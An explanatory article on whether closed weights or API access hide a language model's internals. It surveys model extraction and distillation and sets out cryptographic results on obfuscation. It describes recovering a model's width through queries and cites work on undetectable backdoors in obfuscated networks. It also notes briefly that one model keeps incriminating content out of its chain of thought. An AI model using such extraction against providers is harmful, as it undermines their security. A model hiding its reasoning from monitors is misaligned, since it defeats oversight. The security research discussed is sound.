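# Can closed weights or black-box access hide a model's internals?

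## What is kept secret when a model is closed

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one piece at a time. Its predictions depend on its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and on its weights (or parameters), which are the numbers set during training. Some developers publish both. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) introduces Google models that anyone may download, ranging from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text in and read text out. OpenAI offers the models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) this way, through ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and an API, which lets customers' own software send requests. Developers can also ship a model to the customer's device in a compiled or protected form that is hard to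 read.

A model is closed when its developer keeps the weights from the people who use it, whether on a remote server or inside protected software. Weights are one of several things a developer can withhold, and an outsider may learn a lot about one of them while learning nothing about the others.

### The parts of a model

Software first splits a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model, nearly always a type of neural network called a transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, and another operation transforms each token's list separately. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They exist only while the model processes the prompt, whereas the weights stay the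 same from one prompt to the next.

When the last layer has finished, the model has a list of *h* numbers from which to predict the next token. That list is the hidden state, and *h* is the model's width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the remaining step as

$$f_\theta(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g_\theta(p))$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *g(p)* is the hidden state, and *W* is a table of weights with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying *W* by *g(p)* gives each token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the final values are positive and add up to one. In the smallest model of LLaMA, an early open-weight family from Meta, the hidden state had 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, so *W* alone held about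 131 million weights.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms, the log-probabilities, are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, about 5.14, so anyone who sees all the log-probabilities knows the logits except for that constant. The software then picks a token, usually "Paris", adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A customer of a text-only service sees only the word "Paris".

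According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models "can produce a long internal chain of thought" before they answer. The model generates this reasoning as text, token by token, like any other output, and the provider decides whether to show, summarise or withhold it. The text is distinct from the activations, which are the calculation that produced it.

Training data is not used in this run. It shaped the weights earlier, so a developer can publish every weight and disclose almost nothing about the data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which rates developers each year on 100 indicators, gave DeepSeek 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models.

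Makers of closed models usually keep secret the kind of architectural figures that are public for Gemma 4, a family of open models. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that one member of the family has 30 layers and 25.2 billion parameters. The model uses only about 3.8 billion of those parameters for any given token, because each layer sends the token to eight of 128 small sub-networks, or "experts", plus one that all tokens share. This is called a mixture-of-experts design.

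### Levels of access

Between a bare chat window and a full download lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Access | What an outsider gets | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The tokens the model produces | Log-probabilities, activations, weights, architecture |
| Text with log-probabilities | The tokens, plus scores for some of the candidates | Activations, weights, architecture |
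| Fine-tuning service | A private variant, trained on the customer's examples, to query | The variant's weights, which remain on the provider's servers |
| Compiled model on a device | A working copy of the program | Readable weights and architecture, if the protection holds |
| Full weights | Everything needed to run, inspect and alter the model | Training data and methods, unless the developer publishes them |

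Users who receive only a model's text output have black-box access, while those who have its full weights have white-box access. Access to log-probabilities or fine-tuning falls in between and is called grey-box access. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between prediction APIs, which return a model's answers, and training APIs, which let customers build a custom model.

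Grey-box access varies by provider and by model. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose API returned the complete list of logits. Some APIs returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and OpenAI also let customers add a chosen value to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Such features are meant to be convenient for developers, but they can matter far more than their designers expected. Fine-tuning is also not available for every model. The software directory behind TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists it as unsupported for OpenAI's most capable GPT-6.2 model.

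A company may release models at several levels of openness at once. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 4 Argon, which is closed; Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which, judging by its name, runs on the robot itself; and the open Gemma models.

A closed model's replies also depend on the instructions and filters deployed with it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable, the general-release version, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted users. Two customers could therefore ask the same weights the same question and get different answers. An outsider who studies the replies is learning about the weights, instructions and filters together.

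### Four meanings of "hidden"

Whether closed access hides a model's internals depends on what the person asking wants to keep hidden, and there are at least four candidates.

The narrowest secret is the model's exact parameters. An outsider might try to recover these weights or a different set that computes the same function. If an engineer swaps two units within a layer and swaps their connections to match, every output stays the same, so no amount of querying could tell the two versions apart. Researchers on model extraction (learning a model's parameters, or reproducing its behaviour, from access that was meant to withhold them) therefore ask for *fidelity*, which means that the copy agrees with the original on all inputs. *Accuracy* requires only that the copy perform as well as the original on some task. Two students who each score 90 per cent on an exam but miss different questions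 are equally accurate without being faithful copies of each other.

Developers of closed models can also keep structural facts secret, such as a model's width, number of layers and total size, but the model's outputs can reveal these facts even while the weights stay safe. Carlini and colleagues found the exact width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo by querying it, without recovering its weights. Width often tracks the total number of parameters, so a rival who learns it can better estimate the model's total size.

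A developer may care more about protecting the capability itself. Somebody else might be able to reproduce it through distillation, which means training another model on the closed model's answers. The new model only has to be accurate on the same tasks. Its architecture can be completely different, and none of the original weights need to leak. Developers now treat organised distillation campaigns as a threat in their own right.

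Finally, closing a model makes it harder to find out how it reaches its answers, but secrecy is only part of the obstacle. Someone who downloads the Gemma model with 25.2 billion parameters has its weights and structure, but no explanation of how they produce a given reply. A model's written reasoning can leave things out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its own chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information there. Developers can also examine a model's internals directly, and Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos 5.1 has a section on "white-box analyses of model internals". Outsiders who can only query the model cannot repeat such work.

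A model can be opaque in one of these four senses and not in another. Distillation may copy a capability without revealing the parameters, and learning a model's width from a leak does little to explain why it refused a request. People who give a flat yes or no about whether closed models are opaque usually have one of the four senses in mind but base their confidence on another.

### Why developers withhold details, and what they publish

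OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware and training method. Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 the same year. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the "safety implications of large-scale models". Carlini and colleagues, who quote both reasons, explain that competition matters because these models are expensive to train, and safety because a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

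OpenAI has since widened the safety argument. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) presents distillation as a safety problem with implications for national security, and gives cyber safety as a reason to protect the exact text of a model's reasoning. The concern has shifted from attacks on the model towards how an imitator could use the abilities it copies.

The safety argument for secrecy is strong for weights, since a filter on the developer's servers can't restrain a copy running elsewhere. It seems much weaker for a layer count. Knowing the width makes a model slightly less of a black box, and Carlini and colleagues allow that this might help future attacks, but that danger is modest compared with the commercial value of keeping rivals guessing. A developer could stay silent for either reason, so silence alone is poor evidence of which reason applies.

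Current model documentation covers behaviour in much more detail than construction. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra runs past seventy pages, but its "Model Data and Training" section takes up about one. That section describes in general terms how OpenAI filtered data and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach reasoning, and it gives no parameter count or description of the architecture. Anthropic's card runs past two hundred pages, and its section on training data and process also fits on one page, describing the data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the preceding Claude models from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

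European rules have led to a little more disclosure. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a standard form on which the provider ticks a size band for each kind of data. OpenAI ticked the top band every time: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Those bands have no upper limit, so the true quantities could be many times larger. The only outside dataset that OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI lists categories instead, such as patent repositories and legal resources. The form does contain some firm facts, including that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model and that OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate part of its training data.

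Developers disclose some details when they see a benefit in doing so. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI, at its site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Google named the general type of architecture, a sparse mixture-of-experts, in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5.

In its December 2025 index, Stanford CRFM gave Google, Amazon, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself. The mean score across 13 companies was 41, down 17 points from the year before, though the team had also made several indicators stricter. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists training data and training computation among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The documents from the autumn of 2026 fit that pattern.

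### Holding the program and querying it

Whether outsiders use a chat window, log-probabilities or a fine-tuning service, the model stays on the developer's machines. Outsiders can only query it, and the developer can count their requests, look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and change what the interface returns. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them how much those APIs revealed.

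Unlike someone with only black-box access, someone who holds the program can run it offline as often as they like, stop it partway through a calculation, read the activations, and change one weight to see what happens. Later policy changes don't affect their copy. Theft would give an adversary all of these abilities at once, which is why developers guard the stored weights so closely. OpenAI reports that it encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, and restricts who can access them.

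When a compiled model runs on a phone or a robot, the device's owner holds the program, even if they only ever see an app. The device contains everything the calculation needs, so the model stays secret only if the program's form or the hardware around it stops the owner from reading it. Ideally, the owner could learn nothing from the code that they couldn't learn from queries, but cryptographers have proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

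## Why perfect obfuscation is impossible in general

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but its workings are hard to read. Software companies have long done this informally to the programs they sell, but cryptographers wanted a provable guarantee. Their ideal is virtual black-box obfuscation, under which someone who has the code can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by querying the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues announced in 2001 that some programs cannot be obfuscated this way, so no obfuscator can work for every program. They published the full proof in 2010, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*.

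Before that, there was some reason to hope that perfect obfuscation was possible. Code is hard to analyse, and no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. As Barak and colleagues put it, "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs". They also gave an example of what perfect obfuscation would have allowed. If Alice discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, she could sell Bob a program that used her method for some lesser job, and Bob could not extract the method. A developer who ships a neural network inside an app is in much the same position as Alice.

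### The definition

An obfuscator *O* takes a program and returns a new one. Barak and colleagues model programs both as Turing machines, the standard model of software that accepts inputs of any length, and as circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates with a set number of inputs. For a circuit *C*, the obfuscated version *O(C)* must compute exactly the same function and be at most polynomially larger, for example no larger than the square of the original size. (For Turing machines the limit also covers running time, so the condition is called "polynomial slowdown".) Without a size limit, a table listing the answer to every possible input would count as an obfuscated program, though for 100-bit inputs that table would need about 10³⁰ rows.

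The security condition compares two parties. An adversary *A* reads the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit. A simulator *S* never sees any code: it knows how big *C* is, and it can send inputs to *C* and look at the outputs. For every efficient adversary there must be an efficient simulator such that

$$\left|\Pr[A(O(C))=1]-\Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|})=1]\right|\le \alpha(|C|)$$

The superscript *C* stands for query access, and α is a negligible function, which eventually falls below one over any polynomial in the size of *C*. In words, the simulator can use queries alone to answer any yes-or-no question almost as often as the adversary can answer it from the code.

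The adversary may output only a single bit because a stronger condition would be trivially impossible to meet. An adversary free to output anything could output the obfuscated program, which is a working copy, but a querier can't produce a working copy of a function that is hard to learn from queries. With one bit, the adversary can only answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the original network had an even number of layers. Barak and colleagues chose the easiest test they could for obfuscators to pass, which makes their impossibility result stronger.

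### The safe and the tester

The proof starts with two secret strings, α and β, each of *k* random bits. (This α has nothing to do with the function in the definition.) One program behaves like a safe with a combination lock. It returns β if the input is α, and a string of zeros for every other input:

$$C_{\alpha,\beta}(x)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0^k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

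Another program, the tester, takes a program *P* as its input. It runs *P* on α and checks whether β comes out:

$$D_{\alpha,\beta}(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Someone who holds obfuscated code for both the safe and the tester can feed the safe's code to the tester, which outputs 1. This works however heavily the obfuscator has scrambled the two programs, because they must still compute the same functions. If someone replaced the safe with an empty one, a program *Z* that returns zeros for every input, the tester would output 0 unless β happened to be all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. So the holder can tell a real safe from an empty one by running the tester once, without learning α or β.

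A querier is much worse off. With *k* = 128, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible combinations, so after a billion billion guesses at the safe, the chance of having hit α is roughly 3 in 10²¹. The tester doesn't help either, because it takes a program as input and the querier doesn't have the safe's program. They can submit programs of their own, but each has only a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of returning the right β on α. In practice the querier gets only zeros from both interfaces, just as they would if the safe were empty.

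The adversary outputs 1 with probability 1 when the safe is real and with probability 2⁻ᵏ when it is empty. Any simulator must behave almost identically in the two cases, so it can't match the adversary in both, which gives the contradiction.

The tester as described might run a program that never stops, so Barak and colleagues limit it to a set number of steps. The polynomial slowdown condition ensures that an obfuscated safe still finishes within that limit.

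The argument works because a program is a short description of a function and, unlike an interface, can be given to another program as input.

### From two programs to one

The definition covers a single program, so Barak and colleagues combine the safe and the tester into one. It takes an extra bit and acts as the safe when that bit is 0 and as the tester when it is 1. Querying the combined program is equivalent to querying the two separately. But someone with the obfuscated code can make two copies, set the extra bit to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and run the tester on the safe as before, which completes the proof for Turing machines.

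Circuits are harder to handle because each one accepts inputs of only one length. The safe and the tester both come from the same obfuscated circuit, so they are about the same size, and the safe's description is too long to fit into the tester's input. Enlarging the tester doesn't help, because the obfuscated circuit grows with it.

To get around this problem, the tester can be redesigned so that the adversary feeds in the safe one gate at a time, under encryption. The new tester holds a secret key and answers three kinds of request. It returns encryptions of the bits of α. Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns the encrypted result. Given *k* encrypted bits that decrypt to β, it returns α.

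Someone who holds the safe's circuit can start from the encrypted α and use the tester to evaluate the circuit gate by gate. This produces an encrypted β, which they can submit to the tester to get α back without ever reading β. Someone with only query access has no gates to evaluate, and cannot distinguish the ciphertexts from encryptions of zeros, even though they can use the tester to compute on them.

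This construction needs secure encryption, which in turn needs one-way functions, functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography assumes that they exist, but nobody had proved it when Barak and colleagues wrote. Their result for efficient circuit obfuscators holds without this assumption, because an efficient obfuscator would itself supply a one-way function. An obfuscated safe containing one secret bit is easy to make, but the bit is hard to recover. So if one-way functions exist, the safe and the tester defeat every obfuscator, and if they don't, no efficient obfuscator exists either.

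Barak and colleagues then extended the leak to the program's entire source code. They added a compartment to the safe that returns the tester's full description and another random string when given the input α. An attacker with any working version of the resulting program can rebuild the original source code in time roughly quadratic in that version's running time. Someone who can only query the program can't even distinguish the extra string from random noise. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time can't protect these programs.

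### How far the impossibility reaches

Barak and colleagues showed that obfuscation remains impossible in general even if the obfuscated program may be wrong on any given input with a small probability, taken over the obfuscator's random choices. This matters for neural networks because a developer may round a model's weights to save memory before shipping it, so the shipped copy only approximates the original. Their original attack doesn't carry over directly, because it queries the tester at points that depend on the safe's gates, and a rigged copy could give wrong answers at exactly those points. They fixed this by having the attacker send freshly randomised encryptions each time. Apart from the randomness, each query then contains only two bits and one of 16 logical operations, which makes 64 possibilities, too few to rig the copy reliably against the attack.

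They left open whether obfuscation might be possible if the copy only had to be right on most randomly chosen inputs. Bitansky and Paneth (2012) proved in *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography* that it isn't, again for specially built functions, even if the copy only has to agree with the original on barely more than half of random inputs. Their proof assumes trapdoor permutations, functions that are hard to reverse without a secret key.

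Giving the obfuscator extra resources hasn't helped either. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth extended the impossibility to a setting where the obfuscator and the obfuscated program can both consult a random function. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) also rules out replacing the obfuscated code with a quantum state, which might have produced correct outputs without revealing everything it contains.

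Limiting obfuscation to simple programs doesn't help much, and this extension of the impossibility result is the most relevant to AI. TC⁰ is the class of functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute with a constant number of layers of threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Barak and colleagues showed that their unobfuscatable programs fit inside TC⁰, provided that factoring a certain type of large number is hard. The computationally demanding parts of the construction are encryption and pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key), and earlier work had already fitted suitable pseudorandom functions into TC⁰.

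Unlike the result for general circuits, this one would be in doubt if the hardness assumption failed. New algorithms can undermine such assumptions. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) discusses an algorithm from Anthropic that could in theory solve some of the puzzles designed to withstand quantum computers. Today's codes rely on different puzzles, so the algorithm doesn't affect the factoring assumption. But if every candidate for a shallow pseudorandom function were broken, obfuscators for TC⁰ might be possible.

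### When the attacker already knows something

Barak and colleagues called their own counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it doesn't resemble software that anyone sells. In 2005 Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argued that the impossibility extends to more natural programs when the adversary has other information, which they regarded as the normal case. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him another that decrypts only messages about recruiting. Each program ought to stay secure even though Bob has the other. Someone who buys a shipped model and still has last year's version is in a similar situation.

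A revised definition of obfuscation gives the adversary and the simulator the same auxiliary information. Many "filter functions" provably cannot be obfuscated under this definition. A filter function wraps another function and releases its output only to a user who supplies valid evidence. For example, an authority might sign a certificate only for someone who proves their identity. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, and it holds even when the auxiliary information is unrelated to the program under attack.

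The underlying idea relies on compression rather than on running one program on another's code to see whether it contains a secret. Some functions give random-looking answers on a certain list of inputs. Anyone can query such a function and write down the answers, but random-looking answers don't compress, so a querier can't turn a long enough list into a short program. The obfuscated code is already a short program that gives all the right answers. Auxiliary information that is useful only with such a program therefore helps someone who has the code but not someone who can only query the function.

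*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind of obfuscation, is possible, then virtual black-box obfuscation with auxiliary information is impossible for every family of pseudorandom functions, and for encryption and signature schemes that draw their randomness from such functions. In one version of the proof, the auxiliary information is an encrypted bit that can be recovered only with a small enough circuit that reproduces a given list of the function's outputs.

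Bitansky and colleagues also showed why auxiliary information matters even when the attacker has none. The original definition requires that a simulator exist for each adversary, but not that anyone could find it. A more satisfying definition would require one universal simulator that works for any adversary, given the adversary's code. They proved that this definition is equivalent to security with auxiliary information, so it is impossible to meet for the same families.

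### Programs that can be hidden

Password checking is the standard example of successful obfuscation. A point function returns 1 for a single input *x* and 0 for everything else, so a program that computes it can check a password. The aim is to publish the program without revealing the password to anyone who reads it. Canetti found a way to do this in 1997 under a strong assumption from number theory. If everyone had access to a truly random function *R*, the program could simply store *R(x)* and compare it with *R(y)* when someone tries the password *y*.

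Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, replaced the random function with something that a computer can actually evaluate. The construction uses a permutation π of the *n*-bit strings that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. The obfuscator picks 3*n* random strings and stores them together with 3*n* check bits:

$$\langle x,\tau_1\rangle,\ \langle \pi(x),\tau_2\rangle,\ \ldots,\ \langle \pi^{3n-1}(x),\tau_{3n}\rangle$$

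Each bracket is 0 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. To check a password, the program recomputes all the bits and compares. Any particular wrong password passes with probability 2⁻³ⁿ.

Wee proved security by showing that, for any given adversary, the check bits reveal much about only polynomially many passwords. A simulator can keep a list of those passwords and try each one through the interface. If none of them works, the check bits are no more useful to the adversary than random bits. Reading the code is therefore not much better than a dictionary attack, in which someone tries likely passwords.

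This result has two limitations. The simulator may have to grow as the required accuracy increases, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker than the original definition. The construction also assumes that no method of reversing the permutation does much better than blind guessing, which is a far stronger assumption than cryptographers usually accept. Wee showed that a similar assumption is unavoidable, because point functions could not be obfuscated at all if some algorithm were noticeably better than exhaustive search at deciding whether a circuit can ever output 1.

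Goldwasser and Kalai also showed that any obfuscator for point functions stays secure when the attacker has auxiliary information, as long as that information is independent of the password.

*Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* extends the method to programs that release a whole hidden message when they receive the right password, as the safe does. Cryptographers therefore know how to hide the safe on its own, under suitable assumptions. In the proof, it becomes impossible to protect because the attacker also has a tester built around the same secrets. The paper also warns that the usual definitions don't guarantee security even when someone combines obfuscated programs in very simple ways.

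### Does it follow that nobody can hide a model's weights?

The theorem that perfect obfuscation is impossible in general does not by itself prove that nobody can hide a model's weights, even though a neural network is a program. Each step from the theorem to that conclusion needs further support.

Barak and colleagues ruled out a general-purpose obfuscator by showing that some programs cannot be perfectly obfuscated. *Obfuscation* (2026), an introduction for general readers, says the result holds because code "always reveals at least something" beyond its outputs. This is true in the sense that code is a working copy of the program, which someone limited to queries may be unable to produce. But it is too strong as a summary of the single-bit theorem, since obfuscated password checkers are exceptions if the assumptions behind them hold.

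Neural networks do fall within the reach of that result as a class. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Two of them are enough to build a threshold gate. If *s* counts how many of the gate's inputs are 1, and the gate should fire when *s* reaches θ, then

$$\max(0,\,s-\theta+1)-\max(0,\,s-\theta)$$

equals 1 when *s* is at least θ and 0 when it is smaller. For a majority vote among three inputs, θ is 2: three votes give 2 − 1 = 1, and one vote gives 0 − 0 = 0. Stacking such gates in layers gives any circuit in TC⁰.

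Transformers can do the same. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) studies transformers that receive meaningless filler tokens after their input, which give them more room to calculate. With enough filler tokens, and numerical precision that grows slowly with input length, these transformers can compute all the functions in TC⁰ and no others. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. Attention first copies the earlier gates' values to positions that represent wires, then gathers them at the next gate's position.

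Models that write out their reasoning can compute even more. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a constant-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size *T* can, if it may generate *T* intermediate tokens before answering.

An obfuscator that worked for every transformer would therefore work for circuits that Barak and colleagues proved unobfuscatable. This argument treats the filler or the reasoning as part of the program, so a querier sees only the final answer. Under standard assumptions, no company can keep a promise to provide virtual black-box protection for every network a customer might supply.

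It might still be possible to obfuscate one particular model. The results on transformers show that suitable weights exist by constructing them by hand, which gives no reason to think that training on text would produce a safe and a matching tester. Goldwasser and Kalai's argument covers functions that are less artificial, but it isn't obvious that a language model is among them. The function's answers must appear to contain more randomness in total than any program of the model's size could store. A model that had memorised a million phone numbers wouldn't qualify, because all those digits would have to fit in its weights. It would need to compute something like a cipher, with the key stored in its weights. An engineer could build such a network, but predicting text doesn't obviously require one.

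An obfuscated model can also fail the definition without exposing its weights. It fails if its code reveals a single fact that queries don't, such as whether the original had an even number of layers, which its owner might consider a very minor leak. The proof shows that an attacker can recover the full source code of programs designed to allow it, but it contains no method for recovering the weights of an ordinary network.

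The theorem doesn't apply to a model behind an API, because it concerns what people can learn from code they possess, and API customers don't have the code. Half of the proof is mildly encouraging for the provider, since it shows that someone limited to queries can't find the secret. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) uses pseudorandom functions to construct neural networks that no efficient algorithm can learn from queries, under cryptographic assumptions. Both results concern specially built examples, so neither establishes whether a commercial model's internals can be hidden.

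Some functions meet the definition because queries already reveal them completely. For example, suppose a model multiplies each of three inputs by a secret weight, then adds the products and a secret constant. Four queries are enough to recover all four secret numbers. Setting every input to 0 gives the constant, and setting each input to 1 in turn, with the others at 0, gives its weight once the constant is subtracted. A querier would learn nothing new from the published code. Barak and colleagues point out that any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn exactly from queries is trivial to obfuscate, since the algorithm's output can serve as the obfuscated program. Wee proved a converse, that if the adversary may output anything and not just one bit, the only functions anyone can obfuscate are those that queries would fully reveal.

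Even a perfect virtual black-box obfuscator would protect less than a developer might want. It would hide how a model is built, but the definition allows anyone who holds the obfuscated model to learn whatever they can by querying it, and the provider could not limit their queries. They could therefore still distil the model's behaviour.

It is an open question whether a trained language model is more like the password checker or the safe with its tester. Bitansky and colleagues wrote in 2014 that cryptographers still had a poor understanding of which programs admit this kind of obfuscation. Barak and colleagues did not take their theorem to mean that code must be readable. They proposed weaker definitions that the proof doesn't rule out, including indistinguishability obfuscation, which Bitansky and colleagues later relied on.

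## What weaker obfuscation could hide inside a neural network

Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, compares two programs rather than comparing someone who holds the code with someone who can only query it. An iO obfuscator is secure if, for any two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the obfuscated version of one from the obfuscated version of the other.

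Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, give the formal version. For any circuits *C₀* and *C₁* of equal size with *C₀(x) = C₁(x)* for every input *x*,

$$i\mathcal{O}(C_0)\approx i\mathcal{O}(C_1)$$

The symbol ≈ means that an efficient algorithm given one of the two obfuscated circuits can do only negligibly better than chance at guessing which one it has.

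The proof that perfect obfuscation is impossible relied on telling a real safe from an empty one. Those two programs compute different functions, and iO's guarantee doesn't cover such pairs, so the attack doesn't break it. Someone who holds the obfuscated safe and tester can still run the tester on the safe and learn that the safe is full. But the tester gives the same result for every program that computes the same function, so it can't tell two such programs apart.

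Barak and colleagues, who proposed the definition, also found an obfuscator that meets it for every circuit, but it is impractically slow. It searches through all possible circuits, smallest first, and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the original. Equivalent circuits always give the same result, so the result doesn't reveal which one was obfuscated. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) pointed out in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that this method publishes the smallest circuit for the function, which doesn't obviously hide anything and for some functions reveals a great deal.

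### The best that any obfuscator could do

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed a definition with a clearer meaning, called *best-possible obfuscation*. It requires that the obfuscated version of a circuit *C₁* leak no more than any circuit *C₂* that has the same size as *C₁* and computes the same function. If someone can efficiently extract a piece of information from the obfuscated version, it must also be possible to extract it efficiently from *C₂*.

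For efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to iO. The main step of the proof is that someone who holds *C₂* unobfuscated can run the obfuscator on it themselves. By the definition of iO, the output looks just like an obfuscated *C₁*, so they can learn from *C₂* anything they could learn from an obfuscated *C₁*. The argument fails for the exhaustive search, because the holder of *C₂* would never finish running it.

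How much a best-possible obfuscator hides depends on how much the equivalent programs it is compared with could hide, and that can be very little. Goldwasser and Rothblum give the example of ordered binary decision diagrams, programs that read their input bits in a fixed order and follow a branching path to an answer. Each function has exactly one smallest diagram, and a computer can find it quickly from any larger one. Shrinking a diagram to that form is perfect best-possible obfuscation among diagrams, since all the equivalent ones become identical. But if the diagram checks a password, the password can be read from its smallest form. Wee's password checker avoids this by using a richer kind of program.

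The guarantee must also rely on limits to the attacker's computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that if an obfuscator could withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power, even for a simple class of logical formulas, then the "polynomial hierarchy", a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists expect. Any usable iO must therefore rely on the assumption that some problem is hard to solve.

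### Two networks that compute the same function

Consider two tiny networks that each take two bits and output 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match:

$$A(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,x_2-x_1)$$

$$B(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,x_1+x_2)-2\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$$

Networks *A* and *B* each have two ReLU units. In *A*, one unit becomes active when only the first bit is 1, and the other when only the second bit is 1. *B* counts the ones, then cancels the total if it reaches two. Anyone who reads the weights can see which method a network uses, but nobody could efficiently work it out after indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

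The obfuscated version wouldn't look like either network. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues showed that iO for circuits is enough to obfuscate neural networks (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024). Their procedure converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network.

Two networks might give every loan application the same score but compute it differently. One contains a unit that predicts the applicant's religion from their name and address, and uses the prediction in the score, while the other never computes such a prediction. An inspector with the plain weights might find that unit, but an inspector with the obfuscated version could not tell which of the two networks it was. Both networks' scores would lead to the same rejections, so the inspector could still find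 the bias by testing enough applications.

More generally, iO hides a fact about how a model is built if some equivalent program of the same size doesn't reveal it. For example, iO hides the order of the units within a layer because a reordered network can compute the same function. It can also hide the number of layers if the developer first pads the network with layers that do nothing. Padding makes the file larger, but it also increases the number of equivalent programs of the same size, and one of them may reveal less about how the model is built.

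iO can't hide anything that every equivalent program gives away. That includes anything that queries alone reveal, such as the numbers in a simple weighted sum. For a language model, nobody knows where this line falls. It could be that every program of a feasible size contains much the same internal algorithm, in a form that a skilled reader could extract. In that case even the best possible obfuscation would leave the algorithm exposed.

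The definition also applies only to networks that give the same output on every allowed input. Networks *A* and *B* agree on bits, but if both inputs are 0.5, *A* outputs 0 and *B* outputs 1. If the networks accepted fractions, iO would no longer have to hide which of the two had been obfuscated. Two training runs of the same language model would produce networks that disagree on many prompts, so the definition alone doesn't guarantee that their obfuscated versions would be hard to tell apart.

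### From a broken candidate to well-studied assumptions

For more than a decade after Barak and colleagues defined iO, nobody had a plausible way to build it efficiently for all circuits. Garg and colleagues proposed the first general candidate in 2013. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Lu, Mazor and colleagues, recounts that this candidate relied on an assumption about objects called multilinear maps, and that other researchers later showed the assumption was insecure. A long series of papers then reduced what was needed to build iO, until Jain, Lin and Sahai built it from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied closely.

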